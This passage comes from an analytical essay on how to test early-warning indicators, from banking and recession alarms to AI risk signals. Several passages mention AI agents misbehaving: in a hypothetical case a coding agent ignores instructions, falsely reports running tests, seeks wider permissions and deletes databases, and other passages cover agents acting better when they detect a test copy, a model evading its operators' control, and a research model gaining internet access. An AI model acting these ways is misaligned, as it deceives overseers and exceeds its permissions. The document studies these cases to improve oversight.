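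Beutel and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion. They tried to predict whether a banking crisis would begin 5 to 12 quarters later, using data on 22 crises in 15 advanced economies between 1970 and 2016. They set the alarm threshold without using data from the test period, which began in the third quarter of 2005. Their best logit model, with ten indicators, would have predicted the 2007–08 crisis in many of the countries. The main warning signs were rapid growth in credit and investment, booming asset prices and external imbalances.

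The studies differ because Rose and Spiegel compared countries with one another in a single year, while Beutel and colleagues also compared each period with earlier and later ones.

Suppose credit grew slowly in all of ten countries in 1996 and fast in all of them in 2006, and that five of the ten had a banking crisis in 2008. A comparison of the countries in 2008 would find no link between credit growth and crises, because credit had grown fast in all ten. Across both years, though, rapid growth came before five crises in ten cases, and slow growth came before none. Credit growth would therefore help predict when crises are likely, but not which countries will have them.

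The studies also measured different outcomes. A country whose banks were sound could still lose a tenth of its exports when its customers stopped buying. Rose and Spiegel would count that as damage from the crisis, while Beutel and colleagues would record no banking crisis. Rose and Spiegel also left out contagion between countries, which was probably a large part of the explanation in 2008.

Neither result refutes the other, but both are limited. The logit model's success is weaker evidence than the number of countries suggests, because their crises had a common cause and Beutel and colleagues designed their test ten years later. The negative result shows only that sixty plausible causes could not be used to rank countries by damage, which is harder than what most warning systems attempt.

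AI indicators could have the same split. A rise in deceptive behaviour across all leading models might indicate that a serious incident is more likely this year than last, without showing which company will have it. A regulator could use that indicator to decide when to increase inspections, but would need a different one to decide which companies to inspect, so a tester should score the two uses separately.

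### Revisions to AI measurements

AI measurements change after publication too, and one revision would have changed the date of an alarm by more than three months. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates each model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR first put the time horizon of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, at 2 hours and 17 minutes. In January 2026 it published new estimates, Time Horizon 1.1, based on a larger set of tasks with more long ones. GPT-5's time horizon rose to about three and a half hours.

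If a regulator had set an alarm at three hours, GPT-5 would not have triggered it on the figures available at the time. The alarm would have gone off no earlier than late November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, which METR first estimated at 4 hours and 49 minutes. On the revised figures, it would have gone off that August.

Now suppose that a target event had occurred in mid-January 2026 and that the regulator needed at least three months to prepare.

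| Data | Earliest alarm | Lead time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first published | Late November 2025 | Under two months | Miss |
| As revised in January 2026 | August 2025 | Five months | Hit |

METR had not made a careless mistake, since its original 95 percent interval for GPT-5, from about one hour to about four and a half, included three hours. This suggests that when measurements are noisy, an alarm rule should state in advance whether it uses the central estimate or one end of the interval. An alarm that used the upper end would have sounded in August on the original figures, though it would also give more false alarms.

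New task sets can also make a forecast impossible to score. Croushore gives an economic example from the mid-1990s, when the US government was about to change how it calculated output. Forecasters kept predicting growth under the old method because nobody knew how to predict the new figures, but the government never published old-method figures for the period they were forecasting. The same could happen to someone who predicts a score on an AI benchmark that its makers later replace. The rule for an alarm should specify the version of the benchmark and what happens if nobody runs it any more.

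Reports reach incident databases late. Suppose a quarter has three recorded incidents 30 days after it ends and six a year later. If the alarm threshold is five, a tester who uses the later count will find an alarm that nobody could have received in time. The most recent quarter's count will also tend to be too low, because some reports have not yet arrived. The testable version of IST's Level 3 therefore uses the AI Incident Database as it stood 30 days after each quarter ended.

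The approach of Bouwman and Jacobs suggests a partial remedy, in which an estimate of the final count could trigger the alarm. If about half of all reports usually arrive within 30 days, three reports by then point to a final count of around six. The correction would fail if reporting sped up, for example because a scandal had drawn journalists to the subject. The early count would then be closer to the final one, and doubling it would produce false alarms.

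Testers should use only the data available at the time to decide whether an indicator gave a warning, but use later data as well to decide whether the event happened. The economists who tested the leading index used early figures for the index and judged its forecasts against final figures for the economy. For AI, an alarm should depend only on reports that were public when it was due. If investigators discover two years later that an AI system had evaded its operators' control, the tester should still count the event, and correct the record if that period had been scored as quiet.

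Measurements from inside AI companies are the hardest to test in this way. If a company publishes a chart in 2026 showing three years of sabotage attempts by its own models, outsiders could not have acted on the 2024 figures in 2024. They also cannot tell whether the company would have released the chart if it had looked worse, or whether staff recalculated the early figures with a newer detector. The chart may still help researchers choose an indicator, but the real-time record for an outside regulator's alarm starts on the day the chart is published.

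Companies could fix much of this cheaply by depositing each quarter's figures with an outside body, sealed if necessary, along with the date and the test version. The Commerce Department's old bulletins unintentionally kept this kind of record for the leading index, and Diebold and Rudebusch could check the index only because the original numbers were still in print.

Cole's study suggests how to use such an archive once it exists. She made one forecast with preliminary data throughout, a second with revised data in a model fitted to preliminary data, and a third with revised data throughout. The difference between the first two shows how much wrong current readings harm the forecast, and the difference between the last two shows how much fitting the model to wrong data harms it. If wrong current readings did a lot of harm to an AI alarm, the tester would need faster and more accurate measurement.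 If most of the harm came from the fitting, the tester would do better to reset the threshold using older figures that were no longer being revised.

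## Hindsight selection and the effect of watching many indicators

A tester who uses only real-time data can still be misled if someone chose the indicator because it fitted events already known. This *hindsight selection* can make a worthless indicator look reliable, and the more candidates people search through, the better the best one is likely to fit by chance.

### How luck produces a perfect record

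Suppose a sign has nothing to do with AI incidents and is on 30 percent of the time. The chance that it was on just before each of three unrelated incidents is 0.3³, or 2.7 percent, so three hits out of three would be fairly good evidence for a sign named in advance. But a researcher who checks 100 such irrelevant signs should expect an average of 2.7 to have been on before all three incidents. If the signs are independent, the chance of finding at least one is 94 percent.

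A perfect record is much less likely with more events. With eight, its probability is 0.3⁸, or about one in 15,000, and the expected number of perfect records among 100 signs is 0.007.

In practice, a list of candidates will probably contain some useful signs too. The table assumes that five of the 100 signs are useful, with a true hit rate of 80 percent, and that the other 95 are worthless.

| Events on record | Perfect records expected from the 95 worthless signs | Perfect records expected from the 5 useful signs |
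|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 0.006 | 0.8 |

After three events, an indicator with a perfect record is as likely to be worthless as useful. After eight, it is almost certainly useful, but four of the five useful indicators will probably have missed at least one event by then.

There are usually more candidates than signs. If the researcher can read each of the 100 signs with any of three thresholds and three horizons, there are 900 combinations to choose from. Many of these will be nearly the same, so the number of records that look good by luck will rise, but less than ninefold.

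Economists have searched on this scale since Mitchell and Burns drew up their 1938 list. Some of the series they kept had probably matched past recoveries by luck, which is why Moore's later check of his own list was valuable. Alessi and Detken's best indicator of costly booms came first out of 89, so luck probably raised its score too.

### Studying only the cases that ended badly

A researcher can also make an indicator look good through the choice of cases to study. Someone who studies only disasters can count hits and misses but cannot measure the false-alarm rate, because that requires data from periods without disasters.

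Ecologists ran into this problem when they looked for signs that a lake, a fishery or a coral reef was about to collapse. In theory, a system slowly approaching a tipping point takes longer and longer to recover from small shocks. Its fluctuations should therefore grow (rising variance), and each measurement should look more like the one before it (rising autocorrelation). Researchers often tested these signs on historical records that ended in a sudden collapse.

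Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, showed what is wrong with such tests. They simulated an animal population that dies out if it falls below a certain size. Births and deaths were random, but the conditions never changed, so no tipping point was approaching and there was nothing for the signs to detect. Even so, 266 of the simulated populations collapsed by chance. (The paper gives the number of simulations as 20,000 in one place and 1,000 in another. The larger number fits its remark that about 1 percent of them collapsed.)

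Boettiger and Hastings measured whether variance and autocorrelation were rising over the 500 observations before each collapse. They used Kendall's τ (tau), which runs from −1 for a steady fall to 1 for a steady rise. Many of the collapsed populations had significantly higher τ values than identical populations that survived. A second model, with a different kind of collapse, gave a similar result.

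This happens because a population that strays from its normal size usually returns to it. The few that reach the fatal threshold do so through a quick run of chance declines, which raises both variance and autocorrelation even though the population's circumstances haven't changed.

Boettiger and Hastings argue that at the moment of the forecast, each population was still more likely to recover than to collapse, so the fact that they all collapsed does not show that the signs were right. Another ecologist, John Drake, suggested that the pattern might be used to forecast chance collapses. In their reply, *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), Boettiger and Hastings found the same pattern before any unusually large swing, even in a model that always returns to normal and cannot collapse.

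The "prosecutor's fallacy" in the 2012 title refers to a 1968 California case. An expert witness had calculated that fewer than one person in 12 million would match the victim's description, and the lower courts convicted a man who did. The state's Supreme Court reversed the decision because several people in a city of millions might match. The fallacy is to treat the chance that an innocent person matches the description as the chance that a matching person is innocent. Similarly, a chance collapse is very unlikely in any one lake, but someone who searches the records of many lakes for collapses may well find some that happened by chance.

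An indicator can look less reliable once cases without a disaster are included. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions* found that prices had become more variable before every known crash it examined, a hit rate of 100 percent. It also examined less famous booms and found seven strong rises in variability that no crash followed. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identified classes of systems that always show the warning signs but never have a sudden transition.

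### Lists drawn up after an AI incident

The same error is easy to make with AI. Suppose a coding agent deletes a company's database, and investigators read its logs for the week before. They find that it ignored an instruction, falsely reported running a test and asked for wider permissions. They add all three to a list of warning signs. When another agent destroys data a few months later, they find two of the three in its logs.

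The investigators need the logs of agents that did no harm. In this hypothetical example, 1,000 companies each use an agent for a year, and ten of them lose data. The harmless agents' logs come from a randomly chosen week.

| | Data lost | No data lost |
|---|---|---|
| Agent ignored an instruction that week | 9 | 792 |
| Agent followed all instructions that week | 1 | 198 |

The sign preceded nine of the ten losses, but it was also present in 80 percent of the harmless cases, so its likelihood ratio is only 90/80, or about 1.1. Seeing it raises the estimated chance of a loss from 1 percent to 1.1 percent.

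The investigators could discover this by reading a random sample of 50 of the 990 harmless logs, since about 40 of the 50 would contain the same sign. The people who read the logs should not know which ones ended in a loss, because someone who knows that an agent went on to delete a database will look harder for bad behaviour and find more of it.

The IST warning scheme for loss of control uses eleven groups of cases, all chosen because an AI system misbehaved, so they cannot show how often the same behaviour occurs without leading to loss of control.

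### How to guard against lucky indicators

The easiest protection is to keep a dated record of every indicator, threshold, horizon and event definition that the researchers tried, including those that failed. Readers can then judge how much to allow for luck. But such a record covers only one team. If 50 teams each try two worthless indicators on the same three events, and only the teams with a perfect score publish, readers will see about three impressive results, each with an accurate record of only two attempts.

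Statisticians can also correct for the number of attempts. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the usual 5 percent standard by the number of tests. With 100 signs, the chance that a worthless sign would match a given record by luck must be below 0.05 percent. A sign that is on less often needs fewer straight hits to meet this standard. It needs seven if it is on 30 percent of the time, but only three if it is on 5 percent of the time.

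With only seven past events, the corrected test rejects any indicator that missed even one, which would rule out about four in five indicators with a true hit rate of 80 percent. The correction is also stricter than necessary when indicators overlap. In that case, the tester can instead shuffle the dates of the events many times and repeat the whole search each time, to see how well the best indicator usually scores by chance. Both methods require knowing what the search included, and people rarely write down the charts they glanced at and dismissed.

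A test on held-out events avoids this problem. If a researcher picks one sign from the first five events and tests it on the next three, a worthless sign that is on 30 percent of the time has a 2.7 percent chance of passing, whether the researcher started with 100 candidates or 100,000. But this works only once, because a researcher who tests another sign on the same three events after a failure is searching again. The method also can't be used for the gravest AI risks, because there are no events to hold out.

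A held-out test also doesn't show why a pattern exists. In 2025, the economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported that employment was falling among young US workers in occupations exposed to AI. The pattern could have been luck, since there were so many ages and occupations to compare. But it grew stronger in the nine months after they published it, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026). Since the release of ChatGPT, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the lab's sample of companies has shrunk by 3.8 percent a year in the most exposed occupations and grown by 2.0 percent a year in the least exposed. Luck is now less likely, but AI may still not be the cause. One study the lab cites found that a similar decline in junior hiring could be explained by which jobs people can do remotely.

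Another protection is to state, before looking at the data, a causal reason why an indicator should work. This shortens the list of candidates, because most worthless indicators have no good theory behind them. The reason has to come first because people can explain almost any pattern once they have seen it.

Even a good theory can produce a useless alarm, as Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues found with honeybees in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026). They confirmed with mathematical models that a dying colony should show the slow recovery that ecologists look for. They then examined temperature records from ten hives, five that had been infested with mites and eventually collapsed, and five that had been treated and survived.

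Variance and autocorrelation often rose in the infested hives, as the theory predicts, but they often rose in the healthy ones too. The areas under their ROC curves ranged from 0.32 to 0.53, about as good as guessing or worse. The best indicator was a falling average temperature, with an area of 0.66, but that was the highest of eight results from only ten hives, so it could easily be luck. Proverbio and colleagues also used the same data to choose its alarm threshold. With readings every 20 minutes, the alarm eventually sounded for all ten hives. A study of only the five infested hives would have counted five correct warnings out of five.

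### Twelve signs of an economic takeoff

The Stanford lab also watches twelve US economic series for signs that AI is causing explosive growth. It called this project the Takeoff Tracker in June 2026 and has since renamed it the Transformation Tracker. *Tracking the economic singularity* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026) describes the method. The tracker is meant to detect an economic takeoff once it has effects, as the Sahm rule detects a recession, and the lab deliberately left out more speculative leading indicators.

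The idea comes from a 2021 paper in which the economist William Nordhaus asked whether growth was about to accelerate without limit, which he called an economic singularity. He proposed six tests:

- whether capital, such as machines and software, can easily replace labour
- whether productivity growth is rising
- whether capital's share of national income is rising
- whether capital is rising relative to output, at an accelerating rate
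- whether information capital, such as computers and software, is a rising share of all capital
- whether more productivity growth is escaping the official statistics

Only the two tests about shares pointed towards a singularity, and extrapolating those trends put it about a century or more away. Nordhaus concluded that it was not near.

Stanford kept the tests of productivity growth and the two shares. It dropped two others because they are hard to measure, and a third because capital could rise or fall relative to output during a takeoff. It then added series such as interest rates and electricity generation.

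The lab rates each series by fitting a straight-line trend to data from about 1997 to 2019 and estimating how large and persistent departures from that trend typically are. It then simulates many possible paths for the years after 2019 and compares the actual figures with them. A series at or above the 95th percentile of the simulations counts as strong evidence of a takeoff, and one between the 80th and 95th counts as mild evidence. A series at or below the 20th percentile counts as contradictory evidence, and anything else is neutral.

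Even if no takeoff were under way, some series would get high ratings by chance. If the simulations correctly described a world without a takeoff, 5 percent of series would be rated strong and another 15 percent mild. Twelve series would then get, on average, 0.6 strong ratings and 2.4 strong or mild ratings. If the series were independent, the chance of at least one strong rating would be 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 percent.

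| Rating | Expected by chance | June 2026 | 1 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.6 | 2 | 2 |
| Mild | 1.8 | 3 | 4 |
| Neutral | 7.2 | 7 | 6 |
| Contradictory | 2.4 | 0 | 0 |

The June counts are from an earlier version of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's page. Five or more ratings of mild or strong would occur by chance about 7 percent of the time. By July, the rating for real interest rates had moved from neutral to mild, and six or more such ratings would occur by chance only about 2 percent of the time. On this simple calculation, the July ratings seem to reflect more than chance. The lab sees no decisive evidence of a transformation, and there are two good reasons for its caution.

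First, the series are not independent. Output growth and two measures of productivity growth tend to move together, as do energy consumption and electricity generation, and two of the series on capital involve software. This overlap doesn't change the expected number of high ratings, but it makes them cluster. If all twelve series were copies of one another, the chance of at least one strong rating would fall from 46 to 5 percent, but whenever one series was rated strong, all twelve would be. If the series instead formed four independent groups of three copies each, the chance of six or more ratings of mild or strong would rise from 2 to 18 percent.

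The second and more important reason is that Stanford's simulations for the years after 2019 are centred on the level the trend had reached in 2010 and do not continue the trend. A series that keeps rising as before will therefore drift further and further above them. The lab chose this deliberately, so that the persistence of a trend would count as evidence. The two series that received strong ratings were capital's share of income and software and research as a share of business assets, and the lab describes both as continuing a "historical upward trend".

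Leaving an existing trend out of the simulations can greatly raise the chance of a false alarm. Suppose a share has long been rising by 0.3 percentage points a year, and its departures from that trend have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If the simulations assume no trend, the threshold for a strong rating is about 2.5 points above the 2010 level. By 2026, the old trend alone would put the share 4.8 points above that level, giving it about a 94 percent chance of a strong rating. If the simulations continued the trend, the chance would be 5 percent.

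Stanford's choice is defensible because capital's share of income would head towards 100 percent in a takeoff, so if the share had stopped rising, that would be some evidence against a takeoff. But the share could easily have kept rising without a takeoff, so the likelihood ratio of its continued rise is not far above 1. The two strong series also closely resemble the two tests that were already positive when Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near.

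The same choice makes the test harder for series that used to fall, because they must rise back above their 2010 level to count as evidence. Computers and similar equipment fell as a share of all business equipment from 2000 to 2015, then recovered to the levels of the early 2000s. This recovery received only a mild rating, but it is arguably better evidence of a change than either of the series rated strong.

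Removing the two strong series leaves ten, four of which are mild. Four or more of the ten would be mild by chance 12 percent of the time if the series were independent, and more often if they overlap.

Regular updates add to the problem because each one is another chance for a false alarm. If every year brought twelve new, independent ratings, the chance of at least one strong rating within five years would be 95 percent. The true figure is lower because most of the series change slowly. A Bonferroni correction for a single update would raise the threshold for a strong rating from the 95th percentile to about the 99.6th, but the lab's published method doesn't include one. The lab publishes all twelve ratings, including the neutral ones, so readers can make the adjustment themselves.

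A strong rating for productivity growth would be more informative, because a takeoff should raise it and the continuation of an old trend would not. In July 2026, output growth and both measures of productivity growth were still rated neutral. A rise in any of them would not by itself show that AI was responsible. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, concludes that the recent pickup in US productivity probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI.

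## Why indicators weaken after they are published

An indicator can pass a fair test on new events and still become less accurate later. Suppose the official in the river town starts publishing the gauge's readings, and over the next few years the gauge gets worse at predicting floods. The decline has four likely causes, and each would show up in different data.

| Cause of decay | In the river town | What would reveal it |
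|---|---|---|
| Luck runs out | The gauge matched past floods partly by chance | Accuracy falls on the first new events, even if nobody has heard of the indicator |
| The system changes | Farmers drain a marsh upstream, so the river rises faster | Accuracy falls when the change happens, and similar unpublished indicators get worse too |
| People alter the reading | A landowner whose insurance premium depends on the gauge diverts water around it | The published reading improves, but a private measure of the same thing does not |
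| Action prevents the event | The town opens a sluice whenever the alarm sounds | Floods still follow the alarms that nobody acts on |

The landowner's diversion is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. The law is that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it.

The town needs to know why the gauge has become less reliable because each cause calls for a different response. If draining a marsh has changed the river, the official should reset the threshold using recent floods. If the gauge was only ever right by luck, no threshold will help. If the sluice is preventing the floods it warns of, the gauge still works, and abandoning it would bring the floods back.

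### How much published stock predictors lose

Stock-market researchers have measured decay in more detail than most. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) followed 97 predictors of share returns from 80 earlier studies, including a company's size and the recent movement of its share price. For most predictors, they calculated the return to an investor who buys the fifth of shares that the predictor rates best and bets against the fifth that it rates worst.

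They compared three periods: the years covered by the original study, the gap between those years and publication (56 months on average), and the years after publication (13 years on average, ending in 2013).

| Period | Average monthly return | Estimated fall |
|---|---|---|
| Years in the original study | 0.58% | |
| After those years, before publication | 0.40% | 26% |
| After publication | 0.26% | 58% |

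The estimated falls differ slightly from those the averages imply because they compare each predictor with its own earlier returns.

Any returns that were due to luck should disappear as soon as new data arrive, whether or not anyone has read the study. McLean and Pontiff therefore treat the 26 percent fall in returns before publication as the most that luck could explain. Luck's share could be smaller, since some investors read drafts and trade on them. They attribute the other 32 percentage points to investors who learn about the predictor from the published study. These investors buy the shares that look too cheap, which pushes prices up until much of the extra return is gone. Unlike the landowner, they aren't trying to fool anyone, but their trades change the prices that the predictor depends on.

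Other evidence supports this explanation. After publication, trading in the relevant shares increased, and so did bets against the shares predicted to perform worst. Returns also stayed higher for predictors that rely on shares that are risky or expensive to trade, which makes it harder for investors to profit from a published study.

Such returns might have fallen anyway, because trading became cheaper and hedge funds multiplied. When McLean and Pontiff removed every change that affected all the predictors in the same month, the falls were about 31 percent before publication and 53 percent after it. This reduced the gap from 32 points to about 22, so publication still seems to matter, but perhaps less than the original gap suggested.

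The estimates also changed as the research went on. In McLean and Pontiff's 2013 draft, which covered 82 predictors, the falls were 10 percent before publication and 35 percent after it, and the 10 percent was not distinguishable from zero. Across these versions, the fall before publication ranges from 10 to 31 percent and the extra fall after publication from 22 to 32 points, so the effect of publication is better established than the effect of luck.

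The timing also suggests that trading explains part of the 26 percent, although the figures for single years are noisy. If the whole decline were due to luck in the original data, returns should have fallen as soon as that data ended. Instead, they hardly fell in the first year and fell later, when drafts had probably begun to circulate.

These percentages describe profits and should not be applied to an AI indicator's hit rate, but the method carries over. A tester who records when an indicator's original data ended and when AI developers first heard of the indicator can measure how much its accuracy fell between those dates.

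### The US recession alarms since 2022

McLean and Pontiff could separate luck from investors' reaction to publication because they had 97 predictors and decades of monthly stock returns. There are far fewer recessions to study. The yield curve, the leading index and the Sahm rule have all signaled a recession since 2022, but the NBER has dated no recession since the one in 2020.

| Indicator | Alarm | When the recession should have begun |
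|---|---|---|
| Ten-year interest rate falls below the two-year rate | July 2022 | December 2023, or June 2024 at the latest |
| Ten-year rate falls below the three-month rate | November 2022 | November 2023, or April 2024 at the latest |
| Leading index | 2022 | Around the end of 2022, later postponed to mid-2024 |
| Sahm rule | July 2024 | Already under way |
| Ten-year rate rises back above the two-year rate | September 2024 | April 2025, or July 2025 at the latest |
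| Leading index | May 2025 | Imminent or already under way |

The dates for the yield curve come from *The Yield Curve… Again* (2024), an analysis by the Canadian bank BMO. BMO calculated them by adding the average and longest lead times before past recessions to the month of each alarm. The two-year version had given 11 to 23 months' notice, and the three-month version 6 to 17.

The yield curve's record looked nearly perfect until its 2022 alarm proved false. On 2 August 2022, when the three-month version briefly dipped below zero, *This key indicator has foreseen the past 8 recessions* (Daniel, 2022) reported that an inversion had preceded each of the last eight recessions. BMO's longer count, which starts in 1957 and leaves out the pandemic, shows that the three-month version caught seven recessions, missed two (1957 and 1960) and gave two false alarms (1966 and 2022). BMO's 64 percent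 success rate (7 of 11) is the Gilbert score. The two-year version has missed no recessions since 1980, but it gave a false alarm in 1998, when it averaged 0.02 percentage points below zero for a single month.

When the deadlines passed, some analysts turned to another signal, the yield curve's return to normal. BMO calculated the recession dates this signal implied but expected another false alarm. Econbrowser fitted a model to the three-month version of the signal, and the model also pointed to April 2025. It had almost no explanatory power and missed the recessions that began in 1960 and 1990. Long-term rates are normally higher than short-term ones, so every inversion eventually ends, and the end of an inversion that was a false alarm will probably be a false alarm too.

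The leading index's second alarm is unusual because its publisher didn't believe it. In June 2025, the Conference Board (2025) announced that the index had triggered its recession signal, but added that the Board "does not anticipate recession". A tester should score the index separately from the Board's own judgement, because only the judgement was right.

The Conference Board has also changed the threshold in its alarm rule several times. The threshold for the index's six-month change was −4.2 percent in *LEI for the U.S. Fell Again in August* (2023), −4.4 percent in January and November 2024, and −4.2, −4.1 and −4.3 percent in the February, May and September 2025 releases. The notes describe the threshold as a median, so these small shifts may simply reflect recalculation from revised data.

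The wording of the rule changed too. In 2024, it required an index of how widely the components were weakening to be below 50. By February 2025, a reading of exactly 50 was enough. By May 2025, the notes also specified that the six-month change was an annualised rate. In January 2024, the Conference Board reported a six-month fall of 2.9 percent, which is too small for an alarm at −4.4 percent if the threshold is read literally, but large enough at an annual rate, where it is about 5.7 percent. The May 2025 fall of 2.7 percent is about 5.3 percent at an annual rate. Both annualised falls exceed every threshold used in these years, so the changes to the threshold did not affect either alarm.

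### The Sahm rule's false alarm

The Sahm rule has given one alarm since 2022. In July 2024 the three-month average unemployment rate was 0.53 percentage points above its low of the previous year, just over the threshold of 0.5. Altimetry's *Breaking a rule that was meant to be broken*, an investment newsletter, reported that the reading peaked at 0.57 in August. Mortgage insurer Enact's *Weekly Economic Update for Sept 30* (2024) reported that a fall in unemployment in September ended the alarm. The reading was close to the threshold again in November 2025, at 0.43, according to Sahm's *Real-time Sahm Rule Recession Indicator*.

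Accounts differ on the Sahm rule's record before Sahm published it in 2019. *I just don't have a good feeling about this* (Pringle, 2026) quotes the bank J.P. Morgan as calling the rule 100 percent accurate from 1959 until the pandemic. *The Sahm Rule Trigger* (Congressional Research Service, 2024) lists a false alarm in November 1976, as well as alarms in December 1959 and October 1969 that came four months and two months before recessions began. Those two early alarms count as errors if the rule is meant to detect a recession under way, but as successes if it is meant to warn of one. Since publication, the rule has correctly signaled one recession, in 2020, and given one false alarm, a record too short to measure any loss of accuracy.

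Sahm had said in advance that the rule might fail. In *The Sahm rule*, a post written around the end of 2022, she called it "an empirical regularity" and said that if it ever broke, it would be in the following year. Households had unusually large savings, which could support spending even if some people lost their jobs. If the rule failed, she wrote, unemployment would rise by half a percentage point and then stop at around 4 percent. The alarm came a year later than she expected, but unemployment did stop rising, at a little over 4 percent.

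A prediction like this is better evidence than an explanation given afterwards. But by the time the rule was triggered, Sahm was giving a different reason. She thought the rule was probably overstating labour-market weakness because immigration and the pandemic had changed the supply of workers (Fortune, 2024). People who start looking for work count as unemployed until they find it, so unemployment can rise without anyone losing a job.

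The Congressional Research Service found some support for this. About a third of the past year's increase in unemployment came from people entering or re-entering the labour force, and almost two-thirds came from people who had lost jobs. Removing a third of the July reading would leave about 0.35, which is below the threshold. On this rough calculation, people entering or re-entering the labour force could explain why the indicator crossed the threshold, but not most of the rise in unemployment.

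Three days after the Sahm rule signalled a recession, Sahm said that the US was not in one but was "uncomfortably close" (Anstey 2024, *The U.S. is ‘uncomfortably close’ to a recession, says Sahm Rule creator*). In January 2026 she told Pringle that the labour market still did not follow its typical pattern, with companies hiring few people but also laying off few. If that continues, the Sahm rule could miss a downturn that mainly hurts people looking for work.

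### Which cause fits the recession record

The most popular explanation is that the economy changed. Axios' *America's recession indicators are more busted than ever* reported in July 2024 that several other signs had failed. For example, companies used to cut temporary workers 6 to 12 months before overall employment fell. Temporary employment had dropped by 16 percent since March 2022, yet total employment kept rising. Austan Goolsbee, president of the Chicago Federal Reserve, said that labour shortages during the pandemic had made employers reluctant to rely on temps.

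When several different indicators fail in the same period, a common cause is more likely than coincidence. The six alarms in the table are therefore closer to two or three independent failures than to six.

BMO gives three reasons why the yield curve may now invert more easily. The interest rate that neither stimulates nor slows the economy has fallen, investors expect lower inflation, and the Federal Reserve has bought large amounts of long-term debt. All three tend to lower long-term rates. But in August 2024, the ten-year rate averaged 1.32 percentage points below the three-month rate. The three changes could fully account for an inversion that deep only if they had narrowed the normal gap by more than 1.3 points. They began between 2009 and 2012, so a tester could check whether the gap in ordinary years was that much smaller after 2012 than before 2009.

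Government spending may also explain why some indicators weaken. In the post *Rethinking the long leading indicators*, the pseudonymous economics blogger New Deal democrat (2026) examined four indicators that Moore had identified in the 1980s: corporate bonds, profits, the money supply and housing permits. All four were weak about a year before every recession since 1960, but they were also weak in 1966, in 2022 and from December 2024 to May 2025, when no recession followed. The blogger notes that large fiscal stimulus preceded or accompanied the 1966 and 2022 false alarms. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on two cases that the blogger compared after knowing the outcome.

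Goodhart's law is an unlikely explanation, since nobody was holding down unemployment figures to keep the Sahm rule from triggering. A response to the yield curve's 2022 alarm is also unlikely to have prevented a recession. The Federal Reserve was still raising interest rates that year, which should have made a recession more likely, and the pandemic stimulus came before the alarm.

Prevention is more plausible for the Sahm rule. In August 2024, TheMoneyIllusion's *Claudia Sahm on the risk of recession*, a post on an economics blog, argued that preventing a recession would be a far greater achievement for the rule than predicting one. The Federal Reserve cut interest rates by half a percentage point that September, as RSM's *Why the labor market is stronger than the unemployment rate indicates* notes. But unemployment fell enough to turn the alarm off in the same month, and rate cuts usually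 take many months to affect hiring, so the cut can't explain why unemployment stopped rising when it did, though it may have helped later.

An alarm can also help cause the event it predicts. Daniel quotes a fund manager who argued that an inverted yield curve makes short-term borrowing too expensive and so contributes to a slowdown. If so, the indicator would look more accurate than if nobody saw it or was affected by it.

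### Why a heeded alarm looks false

Suppose a regulator has an alarm that sounds in 100 of 1,000 periods. If nobody responded, 80 events would occur, and the alarm would sound before 60 of them. The regulator acts on every alarm, which prevents 80 percent of the events that would have followed. Only 12 of the 60 then occur, along with the 20 that the alarm misses.

| Measure | If nobody acts | If the regulator acts on every alarm |
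|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 60 of 80 (75%) | 12 of 32 (38%) |
| False-alarm rate | 40 of 920 (4%) | 88 of 968 (9%) |
| Precision | 60 of 100 (60%) | 12 of 100 (12%) |

The alarm is equally good in both columns, but its record looks much worse when someone acts on its warnings effectively. If that action prevented every event the alarm warned of, the recorded hit rate and precision would both be zero. A regulator who judged the alarm by this record might switch it off, which would raise the number of events from 32 to 80.

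Anyone who raised a false alarm can claim that it prevented the event. The minimum safeguard is a dated record of what people did after each alarm, how they expected those actions to work, and what they thought would happen if they did nothing. The claim fails if the record shows that nobody acted, and it is weak if the only action came too late or could not have affected the danger.

Comparing regulators or companies that act on an alarm with any that ignore it provides better evidence, although the two groups may differ in other ways. A fixed threshold allows a fairer comparison. If the alarm sounds at 50 incidents, places with 49 and 51 incidents should face almost the same danger, but only those with 51 will have had a response. If the harmful events it warns of are clearly rarer just above the threshold than just below it, the response is probably working. This comparison is reliable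 only if there are many cases close to the threshold and nobody can manipulate the count to keep it below.

Randomising the response is the best method where no harm can result. Imagine a company whose monitor flags 1,000 sessions in which an AI agent may be about to break a rule. The company stops 900 of them and continues the other 100, chosen at random, in a sealed copy of the system where the agent's actions have no real effects. If the agent breaks the rule in 30 of the 100, the alarm's precision is about 30 percent, and stopping the other 900 sessions probably prevented about 270 violations. With only 100 sessions, the true precision could easily be anywhere from about 21 to 40 percent. The estimate would also be too low if the agent recognised the copy and behaved better there.

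Nobody should randomise the response to a possible biological attack, but a company could randomise less important choices, such as which of two adequate safeguards to use or whether a low-risk alarm leads to one or three extra days of testing. This would show which response works better, but not how often the alarm was correct.

### The pause at OpenAI

According to OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access.

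Nobody can say whether this alarm was correct. The pause and the new restrictions may have prevented serious harm, but if the model would have done nothing more, the alarm was false. The public record would look the same in either case, and OpenAI left no comparable model running with internet access.

The classification also depends on the target event. The internet access was a possible warning if the target event is serious harm outside the company. If the target event is a model getting past the limits on its network access, it had already happened, and the indicators to assess are any that came earlier. Outsiders could have judged the decision better if OpenAI had written down, at the start of the pause, what it feared and how soon it might happen. Replaying the situation in a sealed copy would have helped them more than a written forecast.

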